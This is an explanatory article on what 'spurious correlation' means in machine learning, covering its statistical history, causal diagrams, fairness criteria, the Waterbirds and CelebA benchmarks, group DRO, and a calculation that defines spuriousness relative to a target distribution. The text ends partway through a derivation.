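# "Spurious correlation" as a term relative to an assumed deployment distribution

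## Training data, target populations and the statistical meaning of "spurious"

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern in a model's training data that helps the model predict but that its designers think it should not rely on. The usual example is a program that tells cows from camels in photographs. Cows mostly appear in pasture and camels in desert, so the program can do well by checking the colour of the ground, but it then labels a cow on sand a camel. Whether that is a fault depends on which photographs the program ought to get right, and people who use the word "spurious" often don't specify this. Statisticians have used the word since 1897 in their own sense, which concerns causes.

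### Classifiers and the populations behind their data

A classifier is a program that takes an input, here a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of answers. The right answer for a given input is its label: "cow" or "camel". Nobody writes the classifier's rule by hand. Developers collect examples together with their labels, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the classifier until its answers fit. The ordinary way of doing this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or standard training for short. Given n examples, each an input x with a label y, it looks for the classifier f with the smallest average loss:

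(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the label. Every example counts equally, and the formula has no term for how the classifier reaches its answer. Suppose 95 of every 100 cows in the collection stand on grass and 95 of every 100 camels stand on sand. A rule that uses only the ground is then right 95% of the time, and standard training may well produce something close to it. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

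The ground in these photographs is an attribute, meaning an additional property of an example that correlates with the label. The animal is the core feature, the part of the input that the designers want the model to use.

It helps to distinguish three populations. The training distribution is the population the training examples come from, including its pattern of correlations. The target distribution is the population on which someone judges the model's success, whether or not anyone expects to encounter it. The deployment distribution is the population the model will actually encounter in use. For the animal classifier, the training distribution might be photographs from the web. The target distribution might be a test set in which half of each species stands on grass and half on sand, a mixture that may not exist outside the test. The deployment distribution might be whatever walks past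 a camera at a desert well where herders water both species.

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one on which it is judged or used. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) cites a well-known early case from 2018, in which Beery and colleagues found that classifiers often failed on animals in unfamiliar places, such as cows on a beach. Without a shift, the colour of the ground would remain a good clue to the animal, and a model that ignored it could easily make more mistakes.

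### Correlation, common causes and interventions

Broadly, two variables are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. More narrowly, a correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Correlation in either sense does not show why the variables are related. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if A and B are correlated, then A causes B, B causes A, or the two have a common cause. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) illustrates the common cause with a study of short sight and night lights. Short-sighted parents are more likely to have short-sighted children and to put a light in the nursery. The lights and the children's short sight are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other.

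A causal diagram shows this with arrows from causes to effects:

night light ← parents' short sight → child's short sight

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, divides the paths in such a diagram into causal paths, which follow the arrows from X to Y, and spurious paths, which have an arrow pointing into X. A spurious path can carry a correlation between X and Y, but no effect of X on Y. Here the only path from the night light to the child's eyesight begins with an arrow into the night light. Holding the common cause fixed, for example by looking only at children with short-sighted parents, removes the correlation, provided the diagram is complete.

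The other way to tell the two kinds apart is to intervene, which means setting a variable from outside and leaving the rest of the system alone. Pearl writes the result as P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y once someone has forced X to equal x. This differs from P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x. For example, short sight is more common among children with night lights, but removing the lights would not improve anyone's eyesight.

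Makar and D'Amour draw a similar diagram for image classification. The label and the attribute both shape the image, and they correlate only through an unobserved third variable, such as where the data was collected. For cows and camels, that variable is roughly the region (animal ← region → ground), so changing the ground in a photograph does not change which animal it shows.

Non-causal correlations can also arise by chance in small samples, or through selection. In Pearl's example, two coins are flipped independently. Once we know that at least one came up tails, the results are no longer independent, because heads on one guarantees tails on the other. A curator who keeps only some of the available pictures can introduce a correlation into a dataset in the same way.

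### From Pearson's bones to Simon's third variable

Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, introduced the term in 1897 for a problem with ratios. Biologists of the time liked to divide one measurement by another and then correlate the results. Take three bones, with lengths x, y and z that have nothing to do with each other, and form the ratios x/z and y/z. Both ratios are small when z happens to be large and large when z happens to be small, so they rise and fall together. G. Udny Yule, Pearson's former student, gave the approximate size of the effect in his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the coefficients of variation of x, y and z (each one's standard deviation divided by its mean), the correlation between the ratios is about

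v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

With all three equal, this comes to 0.5, out of nothing but a shared divisor.

Pearson illustrated the point with an imp who secretly mixes up the measurements, so that the numbers in each set no longer belong together. The ratios would still correlate rather strongly. Frets (1937), in *The relation of head-length and head-index of Johannsen and the spurious correlation*, tried a similar shuffle on real data. Anthropologists had noticed that longer heads tend to have a lower head-index, which is breadth as a percentage of length, and some had offered biological explanations. Among the men in Frets's material, the correlation between length and index was −0.43. When Frets paired each length with the breadth of a different head, it was −0.70. Arithmetic alone produced a stronger correlation than the one in real heads, so there was no need for a biological explanation.

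In a passage quoted on a lecture slide, *Pearson's Shock*, Pearson applied the word "spurious" to mixtures as well as ratios. He said that a mixture of several unlike groups will generally show a correlation even if none of the groups shows one by itself. Yule worked on the same problem and, according to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), called such associations "illusory" or "misleading".

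Yule also wrote in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* that a correlation between ratios need not be misleading. If the ratios are determined independently in nature, the absolute measurements show the artificial correlation instead. Which correlation misleads depends on which quantities the causes under investigation directly determine, so Yule's account already required information from outside the data to judge whether a correlation was misleading.

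In *Spurious Correlation* (1954), the social scientist Herbert Simon made the causal reading explicit. He examined a test that researchers already used, which was to introduce a third variable and see whether the correlation survived. The philosopher Patrick Suppes later described spurious correlation in roughly those terms, as one that vanishes when a third variable is "held constant". But a correlation can also vanish this way when one variable causes the other. Rain causes skids by wetting the road, so among equally wet roads rain may no longer predict skids. A common cause can produce the same statistical pattern. Simon argued that the investigator therefore has to place the two variables in a wider system of equations and make enough assumptions to determine that system. The correlation is genuine if the two variables are causally related in the wider system. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness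 and Invariance*, summarizes the resulting sense of the term as a correlation that arises without a direct causal explanation.

### A spurious correlation that predicts well

A correlation can be spurious under that definition and still be useful. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon governs both the tidal range (the difference between high and low water) and how bright the night gets.

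tidal range ← phase of the moon → night-time brightness

The correlation between tides and night-time brightness is spurious in Simon's sense, because lighting the beach would not move the sea and damming the estuary would not change the moonlight. Yet Bell and Wang note that a model which predicted tides from peak night-time brightness might do reasonably well. Tidal range is large on both very bright and very dark nights, around full and new moon, and small on half-lit nights, but a flexible model can learn this nonlinear relationship. The pattern has held for as long as people have observed the moon, so a forecaster who could measure brightness but had no calendar would have good reason to use it.

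The light meter would stop working under street lamps or during a month of cloud, even though the moon and the sea would behave as before. How far the correlation can be trusted therefore depends on where the meter is.

In an example from Eisenstein, a model predicts from the text of a restaurant review whether the reviewer was pleased. Reviewers who mention pizza tend to be pleased, and reviewers who mention sushi tend not to be. Eisenstein gives the combinations pizza-and-pleased and sushi-and-displeased a probability of (1 + α)/4 each, and the two opposite combinations (1 − α)/4 each. If α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive. Among reviewers with the opposite tastes, α might be −0.6, and 20% would be positive. In both populations, swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a given review does not change whether the review is positive, so the correlation is non-causal, like the one between tide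 and brightness. It is also fragile, because tastes vary between groups of diners.

Eisenstein separates two meanings of "spurious", non-causal and non-robust, and reports an argument that they usually coincide. According to this argument, only a few parts of a causal system tend to change at once when conditions change, and in language, word frequencies shift more readily than word meanings. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of non-causal correlations in general, but it depends on how populations tend to differ, and the moon example is an exception to that tendency.

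Machine-learning researchers have mostly defined "spurious" in terms of robustness and usefulness. Bell and Wang coded 65 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts in the first round of their survey, and found very few that relied on causal theory or a formal causal definition. In most of this literature, then, calling a correlation spurious is a claim about whether a model should rely on it.

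### Groups, worst-group accuracy and fairness criteria

The attribute is often a property of people. An attribute such as gender or race is called sensitive if people may think it unfair for a decision to depend on it. In Makar and D'Amour's running example, a model detects pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the patient's sex is the sensitive attribute. The counts below are invented. The model scores each patient's chance of pneumonia as either 0.75 or 0.25 and flags those who score 0.75.

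| Group | Patients | Flagged (score 0.75) | Not flagged (score 0.25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with pneumonia | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Men without pneumonia | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Women with pneumonia | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Women without pneumonia | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Each row is a group, which consists of all examples that share one label and one attribute value. The model is right about 240 of the 320 patients, an average accuracy of 75%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is only 50%. The model has this accuracy, no better than random guessing, both for healthy men and for women with pneumonia.

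Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions for every value of the sensitive attribute. The model flags 120 of 160 men (75%) and 40 of 160 women (25%), so it does not satisfy demographic parity.

Equalised odds, also called separation, makes the comparison only among people with the same true label. Of those with pneumonia, the model flags 90% of the men and 50% of the women; of those without it, 50% of the men and 10% of the women. It fails here as well. (Makar and D'Amour apply both criteria to the model's scores and not to its yes-or-no answers, which makes no difference when there are only two possible scores.)

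A model is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of illness. Among patients with a score of 0.75, 75% should have pneumonia, and as a fairness criterion this should hold for each sex separately. The model meets this criterion, since 90 of the 120 flagged men and 30 of the 40 flagged women are ill. Among unflagged patients, the share is 25% for both sexes, which also matches the score. A doctor could take either score at face value for any patient, but the model still misses women with pneumonia five times as often as men with it.

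A different model might flag 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, whatever their sex. It would satisfy equalised odds, and its worst-group accuracy would be 80%. It would still flag more of the men (57.5%) than of the women (42.5%), because more of the men are ill. A flagged man would have an 87% chance of having pneumonia and a flagged woman a 71% chance, so no single risk score for flagged patients could be right for both sexes.

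All of this depends on pneumonia being more common among the men in the table. That might be true at every hospital where the model will be used, or only at this one because of who happened to come. Bell and Wang describe a real example from Zech and colleagues' 2018 study of pneumonia detection across three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. Each hospital's staff placed it slightly differently, so its position helped to predict how common the disease was there. The token does not cause pneumonia, but its position will remain predictive as long as the same staff keep placing it the same way. In a new hospital, it may predict nothing. If calling a correlation "spurious" means that a model should not rely on it, which population does that apply to, and who chooses that population?

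## How Waterbirds and CelebA settle what counts as spurious

The researchers who set up the Waterbirds and CelebA tasks, two of the most widely used tests of spurious correlation, chose what counts as spurious in them. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds and took CelebA from an existing collection of celebrity photographs. Each is a benchmark, which is a dataset together with a score for ranking methods, and both parts affect which population a model has to do well in. The Waterbirds test images break the correlation that held in training, while the CelebA test images preserve it, so in CelebA only the score penalizes a model for using the correlation.

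### Birds pasted onto new backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues started from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with an exact outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as "waterbirds", and every other species as "landbirds". They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto either a water background (an ocean or natural lake) or a land background (a bamboo or broadleaf forest).

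Because they assembled the pictures themselves, they could make the correlation as strong as they liked. In the training set they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, which left 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. They built the test set differently, with half of each kind of bird on each background. They did the same for the validation set, which developers use to choose settings such as the length of training. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list the number of images in each group, for CelebA as well as Waterbirds:

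| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
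| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

("Dark-haired" here covers everyone whose hair the annotators did not mark as blond.)

A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. On the test images, where the background carries no information about the bird, it gets exactly half right, which is worse than calling every bird a landbird (78%).

According to the paper's appendix, Sagawa and colleagues chose the even split to measure accuracy on the rare groups precisely. That reason doesn't depend on where people will use the model. With the training proportions, the test set would have contained about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. For a model that gets 60% of them right, the standard error would have been about six percentage points instead of two. Sagawa and colleagues say they could even out the groups only for Waterbirds, because they controlled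 how its images were made.

They also warn that an ordinary validation set, split off at random from the training data, would have the same skew and make tuning noisier. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a version of Waterbirds with this kind of validation set, in which only 13 of 1,199 images show a waterbird on land.

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set, but undid the balancing when they calculated average accuracy, because they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The background-only rule therefore gets a reported average of 95%, even though it fails on half of the test images and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

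The paper thus evaluates each model on two populations. Average accuracy measures how well the model does on a population like the training set, and worst-group accuracy measures how well it does on the group where it is least accurate.

### Blond hair and the official CelebA split

CelebA includes annotations for many attributes of each face. Sagawa and colleagues made hair colour the label and gender the attribute. They could not produce more photographs of blond men, so they kept the dataset's official training, validation and test split. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

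CelebA's test set has nearly the same pattern as its training set. Women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set and 93% in the test set, and slightly more than half of the dark-haired people in both. Yet the caption to the paper's opening figure states, for all its datasets, that the correlation between label and attribute "does not hold at test time". This is true of Waterbirds but not of the official CelebA test set. The caption may refer to the hypothetical test populations that the paper's training method is meant to cover, but later papers have repeated the claim about the test set itself. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) says that the gender shortcut in CelebA "does not generalise well to the test set". A model that uses gender does perform badly on blond men, but they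 are 0.9% of the test images.

Gender is also a weaker clue to hair color than the word "shortcut" suggests. O'Mahony and colleagues report that the CelebA training set is 44% dark-haired women, 41% dark-haired men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men, so about 24% of the women and about 2% of the men are blond. Someone who knew only a person's gender should therefore guess "dark" for both women and men, and would be right 85% of the time. In the Waterbirds training set, by contrast, a water background makes "waterbird" the likelier answer, with a probability of 85%.

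Gender can still change the most accurate answer when hair color is hard to see. Suppose a photograph is badly lit, and what can be seen of the hair is ten times as likely if the person is blond as if they are dark-haired, whatever their gender. In the training set, the odds of being blond are about 0.32 to 1 for a woman and 0.02 to 1 for a man. Multiplying these odds by ten gives a probability of 76% that the woman is blond and 17% that the man is, so the most accurate answers are "blond" for her and "dark" for him. With the test set's proportions, the probabilities are 72% and 19%, so the same answers are best.

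Using gender as an extra clue should raise average accuracy on the official test set. Gender still counts as spurious in this benchmark because Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, which gives the group of 180 blond men as much weight as the group of 9,767 dark-haired women.

### Training for every mixture of groups

Sagawa and colleagues used a training method that aims at the worst group directly, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). It treats each group as a population of its own. Waterbirds and CelebA each have four, P₁ to P₄. The set of test distributions for which the method prepares a model is

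𝒬 = { q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + q₃P₃ + q₄P₄ : no q is negative, and they add up to 1 }

This set contains every possible mixture of the four groups. The training mixture is in it, as is an evenly balanced one. So are mixtures in which the correlation runs the other way, and even a population made up entirely of blond men. Group DRO looks for the classifier f with the smallest loss on the worst of these mixtures:

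minimise over f: max over Q in 𝒬 of (average loss of f on Q)

The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on the groups, so it can never be higher than the loss on the worst group. The objective therefore simplifies to

minimise over f: max over g of (average loss of f on P_g)

Training for the worst case over all mixtures of the groups is therefore the same as training for the worst group. If the losses are convex, the resulting model is also the best one for some particular mixture.

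The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it draws a training example from one of the groups and raises that group's weight, by more if the loss on the example was large. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with persistently high losses come to dominate training. Developers need to know the group of every training example, but not of the examples they later run the finished model on.

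Earlier forms of distributionally robust optimisation often protected a model against every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues thought this could produce overly pessimistic models that guard against populations nobody would expect to see. To get a more realistic set of distributions, they used their prior knowledge of spurious correlations to define the groups. Someone has therefore already singled out the background in Waterbirds, or gender in CelebA, as spurious before the method runs.

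Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that worst-group accuracy covers even the extreme case in which the whole test population belongs to one group. But this holds only if each group keeps the same kinds of images. A gull in a car park belongs to none of the four Waterbirds groups, so a good score doesn't show that a model will classify it correctly.

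### What group DRO achieved in 2019

Group DRO did not work well at first. Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, a neural network large enough to fit practically every training image. Once the network had fit them, the loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO could no longer reduce one group's loss at the expense of another's. Test accuracy on the worst CelebA group was 41.1% with both group DRO and standard training. On the worst Waterbirds group, it was 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% with standard training.

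The remedy was to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by penalising large weights heavily or by ending training early. With the heavy penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 86.7% on the worst CelebA group. The same penalty lowered standard training's worst-group accuracy to 21.3% and 37.8%. A network that can't fit every example has to make some errors, and standard training minimises only the average loss, which errors in a tiny group barely raise.

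In a final comparison, the researchers searched over settings for each method and added a simpler alternative that draws equally often from every group during training.

| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
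| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

In the CelebA columns, whether group DRO is better than standard training depends on the choice of target. If blond men are the worst group under standard training, group DRO correctly classifies at least 74 more of the 180 in the test set. Its average accuracy is two points lower, which is about 400 of the 19,962 test photographs. Group DRO is therefore worse on average accuracy, but better if a hair-colour classifier should work about equally well for men and women of either hair colour. That is a reasonable aim, though the photographs alone can't show that it is the right one.

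In a supplementary experiment, Sagawa and colleagues tested what happens when developers don't have the right attribute. They replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four attributes they called distractors: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. With hair colour, these six yes-or-no attributes divide the data into 64 groups. Group DRO trained on those groups scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for standard training.

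The method can therefore tolerate a rough proxy for the attribute. But the experiment's result still depended on gender, because the researchers went back to the four groups defined by gender and hair colour to score it. They could have scored it on people with and without eyeglasses, and their published scripts let users choose a different attribute for CelebA. For Waterbirds, users can change the backgrounds and the relative sizes of the groups.

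### The same images with other proportions and targets

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, rebuilt both datasets with correlations of different strengths. These are the worst-group accuracies they found for standard training:

| Strength of correlation in training | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
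| Waterbirds | 84.4% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 48.7% | 30.3% |
| CelebA | 62.2% | 62.2% | 61.1% | 57.2% | 45.6% | 40.0% |

How badly standard training fails on Waterbirds depends heavily on the designers' choice of 95%. At 70%, the model still does fairly well on its worst group. Weakening the correlation helps much less on CelebA, so something else must also make the worst group hard. Ghaznavi and colleagues noticed that some of the hair-colour labels are wrong, which may partly explain the difficulty.

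A weak correlation may even help. O'Mahony and colleagues trained networks to recognise squares, ovals and hearts in artificial images where shape correlated with position, then tested them on images where the two were unrelated. Networks trained with a mild correlation did better than a network trained with none, and only strong correlations reduced performance. The researchers suspect that the extra signal made training easier, but they did not establish this.

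Researchers still use both benchmarks regularly. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) calls them popular vision benchmarks but objects that such benchmarks cover narrow tasks for which researchers know the groups in advance. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) applies Waterbirds to CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. The paper includes a version with 100% correlation, in which no training image shows a bird on the "wrong" background.

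In October 2026, Jo and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA for their method, POTER. In the same comparison, group DRO scored 90.6% and 89.3%, and standard training 62.6% and 47.7%. The best scores have risen only a little since 2019. The highest are 93.0% on Waterbirds and 91.0% on CelebA, among the methods that Jo and colleagues and Luo and colleagues compare. Both datasets contain some wrong labels, so differences of a point or two between top scores may not mean much.

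Newer methods need fewer group labels. POTER, for example, needs them only for the validation images. It uses these images to build a reference population in which the rare groups have the most weight, then gives more weight to training images that resemble this population. Its developers still have to specify which mixture of groups they want.

SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses no group labels. It sorts each class into clusters of similar-looking images and generates artificial images to enlarge the small clusters. It reaches 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. The clusters mostly match the background or the person's gender, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a small cluster may also reflect something harmless, such as pose or lighting. They, too, use the original groups to calculate the final score.

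Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, keep the same images but change the target. They train on three of the four groups and use the fourth as the entire target. The model also gets unlabelled examples from the target, which are the 56 waterbirds on land for Waterbirds and the 1,387 blond men for CelebA. Standard training on the other three groups scores 48.4% on the Waterbirds target and 35.5% on the CelebA target, and the best version of their method scores 87.3% and 85.0%. Because every bird in the Waterbirds target is a waterbird, a program that answered "waterbird" to every picture would score 100% on it. But its worst-group accuracy would be zero, because it would get every landbird wrong.

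*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of possible labels, which should contain the right one 90% of the time. In one Waterbirds setting, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. So a model's uncertainty estimates can also look reliable for one population and unreliable for another.

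They also resample the evaluation images to vary the correlation between label and attribute, from a 95% match down to 50%. For CelebA, they count blond men and dark-haired women as the matching groups, which reverses the association in the original photographs. At the 95% setting, blond men make up 47.5% of the resampled images, compared with 0.9% of the official test set.

### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

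Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that a method that wins on Waterbirds often won't work well for a developer with a different problem. In the published results they examined, the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Even the results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly on which methods were good.

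They then examined eight established benchmarks and 22 methods, and proposed three tests of whether a benchmark is a meaningful measure:

- Standard training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no failure to correct.
- Different methods should get different worst-group scores, so that the benchmark can rank them.
- The benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty, and less with those that don't.

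The third test requires a measure of difficulty. Bell and colleagues train one model in the standard way and another with extra weight on examples from small groups. They then compare how well each predicts the labels in the worst test group:

K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | standard model) ]

A high K means the model does much better on this group once training discourages it from using the correlation. K is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made the predictions worse. NICO++ is hard for some other reason, so it isn't surprising that other methods do better on it.

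Waterbirds and CelebA did well on all three tests. ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, failed all of them. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues used as their third dataset, failed the third test.

Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value. They tested this advice on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the developer's own data. In five cases it did at least as well as choosing the method with the best average across benchmarks, but the gains were mostly small. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.7% to 59.3%. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures, the advice led to a method that scored 72.3%, compared with 75.9% for the method with the best average. The advice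 is a sensible starting point, but developers would still need to test the method on their own data.

The researchers also warn that the benchmarks "may encode notions of spuriousness whose appropriateness is context-sensitive", a concern that K doesn't address. They say nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because an outside annotator assigned each person one of two genders, which reinforces views that could harm people who don't fit them.

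K measures how much a correlation hurts the worst group. It does not measure whether the developer's users will resemble that group, or whether errors there matter more than errors elsewhere. To calculate K, a developer first has to choose an attribute and divide the data into groups, which is much of the decision that Sagawa and colleagues made for Waterbirds and CelebA.

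## Defining spuriousness relative to a target, with a calculation

Sagawa and colleagues describe spurious correlations as misleading heuristics that "work for most training examples but do not always hold". But few correlations always hold. A bird's shape, for example, can mislead a classifier when the bird is far away or partly hidden by reeds, yet shape isn't usually considered spurious. A more exact definition has to specify where a correlation should hold and how reliable it needs to be there.

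Take two models that both minimise the average loss on the training distribution. The full model can use everything in the input, and the restricted model can use everything except the attribute. The attribute's correlation with the label is spurious, relative to the training distribution, a target and a loss, if

average loss of the full model on the target > average loss of the restricted model on the target

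If the target is a family of distributions, each side becomes the highest average loss on any member. In other words, the correlation is spurious if relying on it as much as training encourages makes the model worse on the target. This definition is a reconstruction of what tests like Waterbirds implicitly measure, and the researchers who built those tests did not define "spurious" this way.

### A bird's shape and its background

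Suppose half of all pictures show waterbirds and half show landbirds. A classifier receives two features of each picture, the bird's shape (waterbird or landbird) and the background (water or land). Shape is the core feature, and it matches the label in 85% of pictures. The background matches the label at a rate r, which is 0.95 in training. Among birds of the same type, shape and background are independent.

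Because of this independence, the evidence from the two clues adds up on a log-odds scale. A clue that is right at rate r adds a weight of

ln( r / (1 − r) )

in favour of the label it points to. In training, shape has a weight of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 and the background has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The background therefore wins whenever the two disagree. For a bird that is shaped like a landbird but stands in front of water, the balance is 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21 in favour of "waterbird", which is a probability of 77%. The most accurate rule in training follows the background in every picture and is right 95% of the time. Without the background, the best rule follows shape and is right 85% of the time.

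Here is how the two rules do on targets with other values of r:

| r in the target | Correct weight for the background | Accuracy of the background rule | Accuracy of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 95% | 85% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 90% | 85% |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 10% | 85% |

The break-even point is r = 0.85, where the background is as reliable as shape. On a target with r = 0.9, the correlation is weaker than in training but not spurious, because a model that ignored the background would make more mistakes. On a target with r = 0.5, like the Waterbirds test set, the correlation is spurious.

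The background can still be informative when the correlation is spurious. At r = 0.7, a model that gave the background a weight of 0.85 could produce better probabilities than a model that ignored it. The trained model gives it a weight of 2.94, which is too high. At r = 0.1, the background is as useful as at r = 0.9, but only to a model that gives it a negative weight.

The break-even point also depends on the loss. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. On a target with r = 0.82, the full model is less accurate than the restricted one (82% against 85%), but its average log loss is lower (0.39 against 0.42) because it is only 77% confident when the clues conflict, which limits the loss from its mistakes there. For log loss, the break-even point is about r = 0.80. When r is between 0.80 and 0.85,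 the correlation is spurious for a developer who counts errors but not for one who needs good probabilities.

Researchers who do state a target don't all choose the same one. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses the r = 0.5 case as the target in its measure of how much a model relies on a spurious feature. For the birds, the test is to replace the bird in an image with a randomly chosen one, keep the background, and check whether the model's output still correlates with the original bird's label. A model that ignores the background scores zero, and a higher score means a higher loss on a population where bird and background are unrelated.

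*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) aims at test distributions where the correlation is "reduced or inverted". That includes a drop from 0.95 to 0.9, after which the background rule is still the better one. But the paper measures worst-group accuracy, which is much stricter, since the background rule scores 0% on it even if r stays at 0.95.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in models that answer questions about images. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on mixtures with between 0% and 100% spurious-correlation examples. As this share rose, both models became more accurate on kinds of spurious correlation they had not seen in fine-tuning, but less accurate on non-spurious examples. The best mixture therefore depends on how common each kind of example is in the target.

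### When the target is a range

A developer who doesn't know r may want a model that does well across a range of values. The usual approach is to compare worst cases. The background rule's worst-case accuracy is the lowest r in the range, while the shape rule's accuracy is always 85%. If r can be anything from 0 to 1, the shape rule has the better worst case (85% against 0%). If r lies between 0.9 and 1, the background rule does (90% against 85%). The developer still has to choose the range, and which rule has the better worst case depends on whether the lower end is above or below 0.85.

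Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, define spurious correlations relative to a family of this kind. They write y for the label, x for the input and z for a nuisance such as the background. Each member D of the family has the form

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) × p_D(z | y) × p(x | y, z)

Members of the family differ only in the middle term, which links the nuisance to the label. The family has spurious correlations if the best predictor for one member is unsuitable for another.

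Puli and colleagues focus on the population where nuisance and label are independent (r = 0.5 for the birds). They prove that the best predictor for this population also has the best worst-case performance over the family if two conditions hold. First, the family must contain sufficiently diverse relationships between nuisance and label. Second, in the independent population, the nuisance must add no information about the label once the input is known.

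The bird example meets the latter condition because the background is one of the two clues. The condition can fail when parts of the input mix the label and the nuisance. In an example from the paper, y and z are numbers, and z is on average a times y, where a varies across the family. The model's inputs are x₁ = y − z and x₂ = y + z, each with some noise. Suppose the model is trained on a population where a is 0, so that y and z are independent. It will give x₁ less weight because x₁ is noisier, so z does not quite cancel out of its predictions. In a population with a very different a, these predictions can be worse than ones that ignore the input. Using only the sum x₁ + x₂ avoids this because z cancels exactly. Good performance on a balanced test set therefore does not guarantee good performance across the rest of the family.

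The choice of range also matters in regression, where the model predicts a number. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues consider populations produced by interventions on the inputs in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020). A model that uses only the direct causes of the outcome has the best worst-case performance if the interventions can be arbitrarily strong. If their strength is limited, other models can do better, much as the background rule does between 0.9 and 1.

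### The single population behind a worst case

Preparing for the worst of many populations can come to the same thing as preparing for one of them. Sagawa and colleagues prove this in an appendix. Let h(θ, Q) be the average loss on population Q of a model with parameters θ. Imagine a game in which a developer chooses θ to make h small and an opponent chooses Q to make it large. It helps to move second, because an opponent who has seen the model can pick the population where it does worst. So in general,

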